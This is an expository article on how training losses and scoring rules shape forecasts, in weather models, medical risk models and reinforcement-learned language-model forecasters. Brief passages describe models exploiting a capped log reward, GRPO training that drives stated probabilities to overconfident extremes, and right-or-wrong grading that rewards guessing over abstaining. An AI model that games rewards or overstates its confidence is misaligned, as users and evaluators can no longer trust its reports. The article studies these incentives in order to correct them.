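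Other developers train models to produce an ensemble, a set of possible weather maps, and score the ensemble with the CRPS. Each map can then show a sharp storm in a different place. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) compares versions of Bris, a model with 2.5 km detail over the Nordic countries. The version trained on squared error produced forecasts that were too smooth 6 hours ahead and much more so at 60 hours. The forecasts from a version trained on the CRPS plus a penalty on spatial patterns stayed closest to the detail in those of a physics-based model.

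The extra penalty is useful because the CRPS usually scores each location separately. A set of maps that each show one compact storm can get the same score as a set showing scattered showers, if both sets give every location the same chances of rain. So the score, though proper, isn't strictly proper for whole maps.

Averaging an ensemble makes the forecast blurry again. In *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), the average of 16 sharp forecasts lost its advantage in heavy rain over a blurrier competing model, because the peaks were in different places and averaging flattened them. The sharper forecasts covered only 35% and 21% of the observed heavy-rain area at two thresholds, compared with 23% and 10% for the competing model.

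The test score can also change which training loss looks better. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares squared error with a loss that separates spatial scales. The model trained on squared error had slightly lower squared error at individual points, but the other model generally did better on a version of the CRPS that allows for small displacements.

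### Losses that count extremes more

Because blurring weakens the most dangerous weather in forecasts, developers often give heavy rain more weight in the loss. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), for example, describes a rain-forecasting system whose loss multiplies errors by a weight from 1 to 10, depending on the observed intensity. This is an outcome weight, so by the tilting formula, the best forecast under weighted squared error is the mean of the tilted distribution. Suppose a location has a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry.

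| Weight when heavy rain falls | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm |
| 10 | 26 mm |

The true average is 5 mm, so a weight of 10 makes the forecast about five times too high on average, but it is still only about half of what falls when the storm arrives. Weighting can therefore make a model forecast too much rain overall while still underestimating the peaks. A test using only the peaks would show improvement and miss the overall excess.

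HRRRCast, a US regional model, uses a gentler weight that rises smoothly from 1 to 3 for intense rain and radar echoes. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that this weighting improved forecasts of intense events without harming those of common ones. Much of their testing uses the critical success index, which divides the number of correctly forecast events (hits) by the total of hits, misses and false alarms.

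This index counts false alarms, but it can still reward forecasting an event too often. Adding a forecast for a case with probability *q* adds *q* to the expected hits and 1 − *q* to the denominator. If the best achievable index is *C*, reaching it requires forecasting the event whenever *q* is above *C*/(1 + *C*). For an index of 0.3, that cutoff is 23%. A model can therefore improve its index while overforecasting as the tilting formula predicts.

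*ExtremeCast* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a loss that adds a penalty only when the forecast understates an extreme. The loss multiplies the error by 100/81 if the outcome is in the top 10% and the forecast is too low, or if the outcome is in the bottom 10% and the forecast is too high. The paper's derivation applies this factor to the squared error, which raises the penalty by 23%, but its final formula applies the factor before squaring, which raises the penalty by 52%. A 10% chance of an extreme would then count as 12% to 14%, so the tilting formula predicts a small upward shift.

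The table shows how far the highest values forecast five days ahead were above or below the highest real values. The full system also includes a second model, which adds detail, and a random sampling step, which widens the range of values.

| Variable | Ordinary loss | Asymmetric loss only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west wind near the ground | −12.0% | −7.9% | −1.2% |
| Humidity at about 5.5 km | −11.3% | −3.3% | +0.9% |
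| East–west wind at about 5.5 km | −9.0% | −5.4% | −1.3% |
| Temperature near the ground | −0.23% | −0.12% | +0.08% |

The asymmetric loss moved forecasts in the predicted direction without overshooting. Only the full system slightly overestimated some variables, and Xu and colleagues consider a little overestimation useful for disaster warnings. But these figures compare the overall range of forecast and real values, so a model could match the real range while putting its extremes in the wrong places. The figures don't include separate false-alarm rates, which would show how many of the added extremes never happened.

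Xu and colleagues attribute the original underestimation to the skewed distribution of record values. The averaging that blurs maps is a simpler explanation, and it would produce the same bias even if extremes were distributed symmetrically.

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) ran a clearer test in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*. They corrected the UK Met Office's two-day ensemble wind forecasts at 124 weather stations with a simple statistical model that turns the ensemble's average and spread into a probability distribution. They trained one version on the ordinary CRPS and another on the CRPS multiplied by a weight that is 1 when the observed wind is above the 90th percentile and shrinks exponentially below it.

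For a normal distribution, this weight should shift the best report upward in proportion to its variance. If the forecast's standard deviation is half that of the station's winds overall, the shift is half the forecast's standard deviation. The results were consistent with an upward shift. On days when the wind exceeded the 90th percentile, the weighted model's CRPS was 26% better. But across all days, its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often. Lerch and colleagues' extremist forecaster had the same pattern of scores.

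Some developers use a weighted loss but limit the resulting overforecasting when they choose a model's settings. *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (2026) describes a rain model chosen partly by a penalty on |log *B*|, where *B* is the number of forecast events divided by the number that occurred. Forecasting heavy rain twice as often as it happens receives the same penalty as forecasting it half as often. This keeps the total number of warnings reasonable but doesn't ensure that each forecast is reasonable.

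### Threshold-weighted training

Wessel and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which stays proper because its weights don't depend on what happens. They counted only thresholds above the 80th or 90th percentile of wind speed at each station. On new data, the threshold-weighted score improved by an average of 0.8% for the 80th percentile and 1.3% for the 90th. These gains aren't comparable with the outcome-weighted model's 26%, because that figure covers only days that turned out windy, which favors forecasts that exaggerate the wind.

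Along with this improvement, forecasts got worse on ordinary days. With the 90th-percentile threshold, the ordinary CRPS was 3.6% worse with one family of distributions and 2.9% worse with another. This can happen even with a proper score, because a model with a few adjustable numbers can't reproduce the true distribution. It has to fit some wind speeds badly, and the threshold weights determine which ones.

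When the researchers added 20 times the threshold-weighted score to the ordinary one, they kept nearly all of the improvement for strong winds with one of the two families, and ordinary CRPS worsened by only 1.6%, down from 3.6%. Averaging the forecasts of two separately trained models worked about as well and let users change the balance without retraining.

Weighted training also needs plenty of data. Wessel and colleagues found little benefit when they trained on a single station, because a 90th-percentile threshold leaves few strong winds to learn from. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) found a strong tradeoff in linear models in the Netherlands, even with tuned weights.

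The weights may help even when a model could be exactly right. In one simulation, Wessel and colleagues used 1,000 draws to estimate where most values lie and how heavy the upper tail is. They estimated the first well but not the second when they used the ordinary CRPS, with the reverse result for the threshold-weighted version.

### Rebalanced medical risk models

Medical researchers often reweight cases for a different reason. If only a few patients have a disease, a model can be right most of the time by classifying everyone as healthy. To avoid this, they balance the training data by discarding healthy patients, duplicating sick ones or creating artificial sick ones. Each method acts as an outcome weight on the rare disease.

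van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three on women with ovarian tumors. Their training data had 518 malignant tumors and 2,177 benign ones, so balancing should multiply the predicted odds of cancer by 2,177/518, or about 4.2. A woman with a true risk of 20% would get a predicted risk of 51%.

The result matched the formula closely. The researchers measured how much they had to add to each prediction's log odds to make the predictions right on average. The formula implies a correction of −1.44, and the balanced models using ordinary logistic regression or a variant of it needed between −1.32 and −1.50. Models trained on the original data needed almost no correction.

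Balancing didn't help the models tell malignant tumors from benign ones either. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number doesn't change how they rank. With or without balancing, the models gave a randomly chosen malignant tumor a higher risk than a randomly chosen benign one about 80% of the time.

When the researchers labeled every patient above 50% as high risk, the ordinary model found only 31% of the cancers, while the balanced models found about 70% to 75%. Lowering the ordinary model's cutoff to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumors in the training data, had much the same effect as balancing without distorting the probabilities. For doctors who would act only on risks of 30% or more, the balanced models' inflated risk estimates led to so much unnecessary treatment that treating nobody would have been better.

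The distortion is larger for rarer events. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model that gave a weight of 124/125 to people who died and 1/125 to everyone else. This weighting multiplies the predicted odds by 124, so a true risk of 1% should become about 56%.

Researchers can undo a constant factor by refitting one number, the model's intercept, on data with the original mix of patients. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports this correction for a model of artery damage in children with Kawasaki disease. Before the correction, the model predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred. Afterwards, the predicted and actual totals matched, and the Brier score fell from 0.201 to 0.022. The model still overestimated the risk for children at the high end. Changing the intercept can't fix this because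 it shifts every child's log odds by the same amount.

In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, balanced models overstated the odds of death by a factor of roughly 3 to 7. Lighter balancing and later recalibration both helped, although the test data contained only 13 deaths. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports that a reweighted model's highest risks were still too extreme after a more flexible recalibration, and attributes this to the reweighting. But flexible recalibration should remove the constant factor that reweighting introduces if there is enough data, so overfitting is at least as likely a cause.

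### Equitable scores

With balanced data and a cutoff of 50%, a model labels a patient high risk whenever the risk is above average. Meteorologists have built the same rule into equitable scores, which give every constant forecast the same expected score when the weather follows its usual pattern. These scores are meant to keep forecasters from gaining an advantage by always predicting the more common outcome, whether that is rain or no rain.

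In a place where it rains on 10% of days, a score might give a penalty of 0.9 for missing rain and 0.1 for a false alarm. Always forecasting dry weather then has an average daily penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Always forecasting rain has the same average penalty, 0.9 × 0.1, so the score is equitable. If a forecaster thinks tomorrow's chance of rain is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.08 for forecasting rain and 0.18 for forecasting dry weather. The forecaster should forecast rain even though dry weather is four times as likely, because the chance of rain is higher than usual.

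Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, extended this reasoning to amounts of rain. Many equitable scores add up such penalties over a range of thresholds. The forecast should be above a given threshold if the chance of exceeding that threshold is higher than usual. The best single forecast is therefore a crossing point, an amount of rain at which the chance of exceeding it goes from above the local norm to below it. If there are several crossing points, which one is best depends on the score.

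Taggart and Loveday imagine one weather system moving over nine places with different climates. At each place, the forecaster believes there is a 65% chance of rain, with mean rainfall of 2.9 mm and median rainfall of 2.5 mm. The table applies their formulas to the driest and wettest places.

| Chance of more than | Forecaster's belief | Usual chance, driest place | Usual chance, wettest place |
|---|---|---|---|
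| 0 mm | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 mm | 23% | 3.5% | 38% |
| 10 mm | 2.5% | 1.4% | 19% |
| 11.6 mm | 1.1% | 1.1% | 15% |

In the driest place, rainfall is more likely than usual to exceed each amount up to 11.6 mm, so the best forecast is 11.6 mm, even though the forecaster sees only a 1% chance of more. In the wettest place, rainfall is less likely than usual to exceed any given amount, so the best forecast is 0 mm, despite a 65% chance of rain. A reader needs to know the local climate to interpret either forecast.

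Equitable scores also exist for probability forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson had argued that no proper score can be equitable, but their proof covers only smooth scores. Taggart and Loveday found proper equitable scores that jump at the event's usual frequency. These scores distinguish only between forecasts above and below that frequency. If it usually rains on 10% of days, forecasts of 11% and 99% get the same score. Forecasters therefore have little reason to report an accurate probability, although they gain nothing by lying.

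### Ranking weather models by SEEPS

SEEPS, the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space, is an equitable score that researchers often use to compare rain forecasts from AI and physics-based models. It sorts daily rainfall into dry (up to 0.2 mm), light and heavy, and sets the boundary between light and heavy so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain at each location. If a forecaster gives dry weather a 40% chance, light rain 50% and heavy rain 10%, the expected penalties depend on how often the location is dry.

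| Usual share of dry days | Forecast dry | Forecast light | Forecast heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A model can get a better SEEPS score by forecasting too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones, without predicting the weather any better. Training on squared error encourages a model to output the mean, which puts it at a disadvantage under SEEPS. A forecast of 2.9 mm would be in the best SEEPS category at only two of Taggart and Loveday's nine places.

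SEEPS's designers said that equitability discourages biased forecasts and brings the range of forecasts closer to the range of real weather. Taggart and Loveday tested this with a normally distributed quantity and a perfectly calibrated forecaster. When the unpredictable part had twice the standard deviation of the predictable part, forecasts of the mean, which are best under squared error, varied 0.45 times as much as the outcomes, while the best forecasts under equitable scores varied 4.2 times as much. When the predictable part had twice the standard deviation of the unpredictable part, the figures were 0.89 and 1.6. Squared error thus makes forecasts vary too little, while equitable scores make them vary too much, by a wider margin in both cases.

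The designers also showed that SEEPS resists a kind of hedging in which someone relabels a set of forecasts after seeing how they turned out. Taggart and Loveday reply that this has no bearing on which forecast someone should issue beforehand to get the best expected score. They show in theory how a SEEPS ranking could mislead, but not that any published ranking is wrong.

Like Gneiting, they recommend choosing a score that fits the target. Their main example is the mean, which has the advantage that daily means add up to the mean for a week or a river basin. Squared error would suit that target, although it may favor smooth AI forecasts over physics-based ones. They also describe a score that uses the same three categories as SEEPS and whose best forecast is always the category that contains the mean.

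*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes a way to compare models without requiring them to share a target. Evaluators first use past results to convert each model's single-value forecasts into probability distributions, then score those with the CRPS. This removes much of the advantage a model gets from a training loss that resembles the test score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds threshold weights to focus the comparison on extremes. However, the conversion also corrects a model's calibration errors. A model that consistently forecasts twice as much rain as falls could rank first, even though its raw forecasts would badly mislead anyone who used them.

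## Training language models to state probabilities

A weather model outputs numbers, so engineers can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change its penalty. A language model usually writes its forecast as text, often several paragraphs of reasoning that end in a figure such as "0.7", so engineers can't calculate this directly. Developers use reinforcement learning instead. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes the words in high-scoring answers more likely.

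A typical question is whether US inflation will be at least 4% in an official report due in two months. The model reads news published before a cutoff date and writes a probability. Once the outcome is known, the training program calculates a reward, such as the negative of the Brier penalty. Developers can avoid the two-month wait by using questions that have already resolved and withholding everything published after the cutoff.

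For a model, the event's true chance given the evidence takes the place of the forecaster's belief. This is how often the event would happen across many questions with the same evidence. The model isn't told the true chance, but a proper score gives the highest average reward for reporting it. Whether training moves the model's reports toward that chance also depends on how the training method uses the reward.

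### How GRPO compares answers

A reward means little by itself, because a Brier penalty of 0.2 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics, handles this by comparing several answers to the same question. The model writes *G* answers, often between 4 and 16, and each answer *i* gets an advantage

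*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *R*ᵢ is its reward, *R̄* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Subtracting the average doesn't change which report is best. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/*G*, where *G* is the number of answers. With 16 answers, the expected update shrinks by about 6%.

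Dividing by the standard deviation is also harmless when each question has one fixed correct answer, as in mathematics. It then changes how much each question counts. In forecasting, however, a question could have turned out either way, and the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model writes three answers. The last two columns give each answer's advantage, averaged over the two possible outcomes.

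| Stated probability | Brier reward if the event happens | Brier reward if it doesn't | Average advantage without dividing | Average advantage with dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.12 | −0.42 | −0.0008 | −0.52 |
| 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.0017 | +0.06 |
| 0.75 | −0.06 | −0.56 | −0.0008 | +0.46 |

Training favors the accurate answer when the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, but favors 0.75 when they are. The three rewards have a standard deviation of 0.025 if the event happens and 0.057 if it doesn't, so dividing enlarges the differences between them more than twice as much when the event happens. Events that happen therefore count for more, as they would under an outcome weight.

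### The target that dividing creates

Ye and colleagues give the general formula in their Proposition 2. Let *q*(*k*) be the true chance of outcome *k*, and let *σ*ₖ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's answers would receive if *k* occurred. In a very large group, the expected update pushes the model's reports toward

*q̃*(*k*) = [*q*(*k*) / (*σ*ₖ + *ε*)] / Σⱼ [*q*(*j*) / (*σ*ⱼ + *ε*)].

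This is the tilting formula for outcome weights, with each outcome weighted by 1/(*σ*ₖ + *ε*). The target equals the true distribution only if all the standard deviations are the same.

Suppose the model's answers about a yes-or-no event cluster closely around a probability *m*. Under the Brier score, a small change in the report changes the reward in proportion to 1 − *m* if the event happens and to *m* if it doesn't. The standard deviations of the rewards have the same proportions, so dividing by them gives the case where the event happens *m*/(1 − *m*) times as much weight as the case where it doesn't. The target's odds are then the true odds multiplied by *m*/(1 − *m*).

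If the true chance is 0.7 and the answers cluster around 0.7, the true odds and the weight are both 2.33. Multiplying them gives target odds of 5.44, a probability of about 0.84, so training pushes accurate answers too high. Once the answers cluster around 0.84, the weight rises to 5.44 and the target moves to 0.93. The next target is 0.97, and the answers keep rising until they reach the highest probability the model can state.

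This happens even when the reports start low. If the answers cluster around 0.2, the first target is only 0.37, but each later target is higher and the reports eventually pass 0.7. When the true chance is below one half, the reports fall toward 0 in the same way.

These are the best reports under the linear score, and when the answers are closely grouped, the divided reward has exactly the same linear form. It rises evenly with the stated probability if the event happens and falls at the same rate if it doesn't. The division removes the difference in slope between the two outcomes that made the Brier score proper. Every smooth proper score, including the log score, has the same ratio of slopes, so switching to another one wouldn't help.

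The distortion is small when a model's answers vary widely. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated an event with a true chance of 70%. When the model was equally likely to state any probability from 1% to 99%, dividing hardly changed which answers had the largest advantage. As the answers gathered near the true chance, overconfident answers gained an unearned advantage, which was larger for more extreme answers. The problem therefore gets worse during training, as answers to the same question become more alike.

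With more than two outcomes, dividing rewards by their standard deviation can also flatten a forecast. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. The model's answers cluster around these figures, varying only the first candidate's chance and splitting the rest equally between the other two. The rewards then vary 1.5 times as much if the first candidate wins as they do if another candidate wins. Dividing therefore gives the first candidate's victory less weight, and the target forecast becomes about 31%, 35% and 35%. Ye and colleagues show that the target is sharper than the true distribution if rewards have smaller standard deviations under the more likely outcomes. Otherwise, the target may be flatter or shift probability between outcomes.

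The proof assumes that every answer in a group uses the same evidence, whereas Ye and colleagues' model searches separately for each answer. It also describes the direction of only one update, because the weights change whenever the model's answers do.

### Tests with and without dividing

Bereket and Leskovec first used a simple model that picks one of 99 probabilities for each question. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and used the log score as the reward. With the division, the model learned to state 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category with a higher rate. Without the division, its forecasts were well calibrated.

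They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, to predict the results of real biology experiments. Each question asked whether suppressing one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. They tested the model on genes that were not in the training data.

Calibration error is the gap between the forecasts and the actual frequency, averaged across ten bins of forecasts grouped by stated probability. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model put the actual outcome above 50%.

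| Test | Calibration error with dividing | Calibration error without | Accuracy with dividing | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed because moving a forecast from 70% to 99% leaves it on the same side of 50%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage. The models trained with dividing were also slightly worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, probably because a model that assigns 99% to both an event with a 60% chance and one with a 95% chance can't rank one above the other.

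Two other training methods, PPO and RLOO, gave calibrated forecasts in both tests. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. Neither method divides by the standard deviation, which supports the explanation that dividing by it caused the overconfidence.

The gene experiment may overstate how much damage a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec chose the stage of training at which the other methods scored best on separate validation questions, then evaluated the divided version at the same stage. The divided version's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, so a developer who watched that reward would probably have stopped training sooner.

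Ye and colleagues ran a larger test with GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched a news archive limited to articles available on each forecast date. They trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and tested it on 230 later events, most with more than two possible outcomes. Each event had several forecast dates, and the model gave four answers per date, for a total of 3,188 forecasts. They trained one pair of models on the Brier score and another on the log score. Within each pair, the models differed only in whether GRPO divided the rewards.

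| Reward | Brier score with dividing | Brier score without | Log score with dividing | Log score without | Unusable answers with dividing | Unusable answers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 | 10 | 13 |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731 in the main evaluation, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training with dividing therefore left the model about as good as a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability, even though both rewards were essentially proper.

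Part of this gap comes from unusable answers rather than distorted probabilities. Unusable answers received the worst possible score, and the model trained on the Brier score with dividing produced 121 of them. Leaving out each model's unusable answers reduces the first row's Brier scores to about 0.71 and 0.67, which removes roughly half of the gap there, but it hardly changes the gap in the second row. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were usable from both models in a pair, the models trained without dividing still had significantly better Brier and log scores.

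Dividing mainly harmed calibration. The models trained with it gave more confident forecasts than those trained without it, as the yes-or-no theory predicts, but separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones about as well. The accuracy of their top choices didn't differ significantly (p = 0.099 and 0.114), although this doesn't rule out a small difference.

Without dividing, the fully trained model improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. To find out why, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same saved articles, and the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. When they kept the model reading the articles the same and switched to articles the trained model had found, the score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller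 part came from finding better evidence.

Their log reward treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, so it has the same small flaw as the CDC's capped log score. On a yes-or-no question, a model can gain at most about 0.001 in reward by exploiting this.

### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless only if each answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers. Some developers now reward a model for giving varied answers, or for reproducing the spread of opinion in a population. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that with such rewards, subtracting the average changes what the model learns, even without dividing by the standard deviation.

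Suppose 60% of people in a country answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no, and a developer wants a model to answer in the same proportions. One suitable reward for each answer is twice the share of people who gave that answer, minus the fraction of the model's other sampled answers that match it. On average, this reward is highest when the frequencies of the model's answers match those of people's answers, and it falls with the squared difference between the two. Because the model never states a probability, the reward is in effect a Brier score for the frequencies of its answers.

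Suppose GRPO compares two answers at a time. If both are yes, they receive the same reward, so neither has an advantage. If they differ, no matching penalty applies, and the yes answer receives 1.2 while the no answer receives 0.8. Training therefore favors yes until the model gives that answer every time.

GRPO in effect rewards an answer for lowering the rewards of the others. In a group of *K* answers, its expected update credits each answer with its own reward minus 1/(*K* − 1) times its total effect on the others' rewards. The correct update would add that total effect instead. Larger groups reduce the error but don't remove it. In the survey example, the model would settle at 80% yes with groups of four, 73% with groups of eight, and about 70% with very large groups.

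Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on survey questions from many countries. They measured error as the squared difference between the model's answer frequencies and people's, on questions the model hadn't trained on. The untrained model's error was 0.20. Training with GRPO in groups of two raised it to 0.49, because the model nearly always gave the majority's answer. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. It lowered the error to 0.08. With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO's error was 0.18, barely below the untrained model's.

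An ordinary forecasting reward doesn't have this problem because it depends only on an answer's own probability and whether the event happened, but adding a reward for disagreeing with the group would introduce it.

### One model trained on five proper scores

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters when training preserves the score's incentives. They trained the same model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, on five proper scores. All five training runs used the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, eight answers per question and 200 training steps, and none divided by the standard deviation.

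The five rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, and two scores from the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near one half. Turtel and colleagues then tested each version on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question.

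| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | −0.513 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | −0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | −0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | −0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | −0.554 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | −0.559 |

All five versions had a significantly better Brier score than the untrained model. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. Training with any of the four rewards other than Beta(8,8) improved the score by about 0.02, much more than the differences among those four, which were at most about 0.003.

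The rewards still produced different forecasters because proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize each misreport, and GRPO uses those penalties to update the model when it compares eight answers. After 200 steps, training has corrected the errors that most affected the model's reward but may have barely reduced the others.

This effect can be large under Beta(8,8). If the true chance is 5%, reporting 15% lowers the expected reward by only about 0.00005. If the true chance is 45%, reporting 55% lowers it by about 0.015, or 300 times as much. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. Fewer than a third of the events in the data happened, so many questions probably had low true chances, where the Beta(8,8) reward gives the model little guidance. That may be why the Beta(8,8) version was the worst calibrated of the five.

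A proper reward can also penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) constructs families of rewards that are always highest for honest confidence but favor errors in one direction, either overconfidence or underconfidence. If a model's answers still vary when training ends, this asymmetry could affect its average report.

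The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because Turtel and colleagues trained each version only once. Training involves random choices, so a second run with the same reward can produce a different forecaster. When they repeated the log and Brier versions three times each, the order reversed. The log versions averaged a Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier versions 0.1662, with individual runs ranging from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The log versions were better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, but the ranges overlapped.

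Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate forecast errors into bias, noise and a lack of useful information. In the repeated runs, the Brier versions' forecasts still contained more information about the outcomes, while the log versions' forecasts had less bias and noise. Someone who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier version, since averaging removes some of the noise. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but three runs per reward on one base model are too few to establish a general rule.

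The Beta(8,8) version averaged 2,692 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, compared with 363 for the spherical version, so some of the difference in performance may come from the amount of reasoning. All five versions also used the same training settings, which may have suited some rewards better than others.

### Caution in untrained forecasters

Models without forecasting training often seem to give probabilities too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports this tendency in language models and illustrates it with a model that gives 60% to an event with a true chance of about 85%. Even when an outcome is certain, models often give 95% on the grounds that something unexpected might happen.

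Turtel and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their untrained model gave low probabilities much less often than the trained versions did, although most of the events didn't happen. But the model may have overestimated the chance of change, which would raise low forecasts just as moderating them would.

Alur and colleagues suspect that the caution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers people like better. This is plausible if people prefer cautious answers, but Alur and colleagues didn't test it by comparing models before and after such training. If they are right, the models are cautious because of an earlier reward unrelated to forecasting accuracy.

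The AIA Forecaster corrects for caution after the model has made its forecasts. Several copies of a model research each question separately, and another copy does further searches to settle their disagreements. A final step moves the combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to the power √3, or about 1.73. This is a simple form of Platt scaling, a standard method for recalibrating probabilities. It turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 20% into 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

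Alur and colleagues found that simple stretching often improved forecasts considerably. Their full system, including this step, performed about as well as expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions. The stretch is much milder than their own example of caution would require, since moving a forecast from 60% to 85% means raising its odds to a power of about 4.3.

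Stretching makes accurate forecasts worse. If the true chance is 80%, stretching a forecast from 80% to 92% raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.160 to 0.174. Whether stretching helps overall therefore depends on how cautious the model is, which can vary between systems.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) later tested stretching on forecasts that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made for 1,587 ForecastBench questions with the help of news searches. Stretching worsened the average Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. One possible reason is that GPT-5.1 is less cautious than earlier models. Another is that these forecasts came from single runs, whereas the AIA Forecaster stretches a combined forecast. Combining often makes a forecast too moderate because each forecaster may have evidence that the others lack, which is why the Good Judgment Project extremized its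 crowd forecasts.

A correction can instead depend on the question. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trains a separate model to read the question and an initial forecast and return an adjusted one. A model with a billion parameters improved the calibration of much larger models. It needs only forecasts from those models, so it also works with commercial models that users can't retrain.

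Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and then revise all the forecasts together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, to 0.1375, but when the researchers withheld the reasoning, the score fell by only 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from reconsidering the evidence, which applying a fixed stretch to the forecasts cannot do.

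The loss used to train this model adds together the Brier penalty, a penalty for logically inconsistent forecasts and a penalty for moving away from GPT-5.1's original forecast, with roughly equal weights, so it isn't strictly a proper score. If the Brier penalty and the penalty for moving had exactly equal weights and consistency weren't an issue, the best report would be halfway between the true chance and the original forecast. For a true chance of 90% and an original forecast of 60%, that is 75%. The revised forecasts were still more accurate than the originals, because moving a forecast only halfway to the true chance still brings it closer.

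## Rewards for right answers, stated confidence and abstaining

The models in the previous section forecast events they couldn't influence. Developers more often train language models on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and may also want a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. The model is then forecasting an event it can influence, because it can always give a wrong answer on purpose.

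### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a chance *q* of being right expects a reward of *q* from answering and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and is better whenever *q* is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this holds whatever the answerer believes, provided that one of a finite list of possible answers is right.

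The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether it states 99% or 50% confidence. As a score for confidence, the reward is proper but not strictly proper, so training on it gives a model no incentive to correct its overconfidence. Human or AI judges who favor confident wording can make the overconfidence worse.

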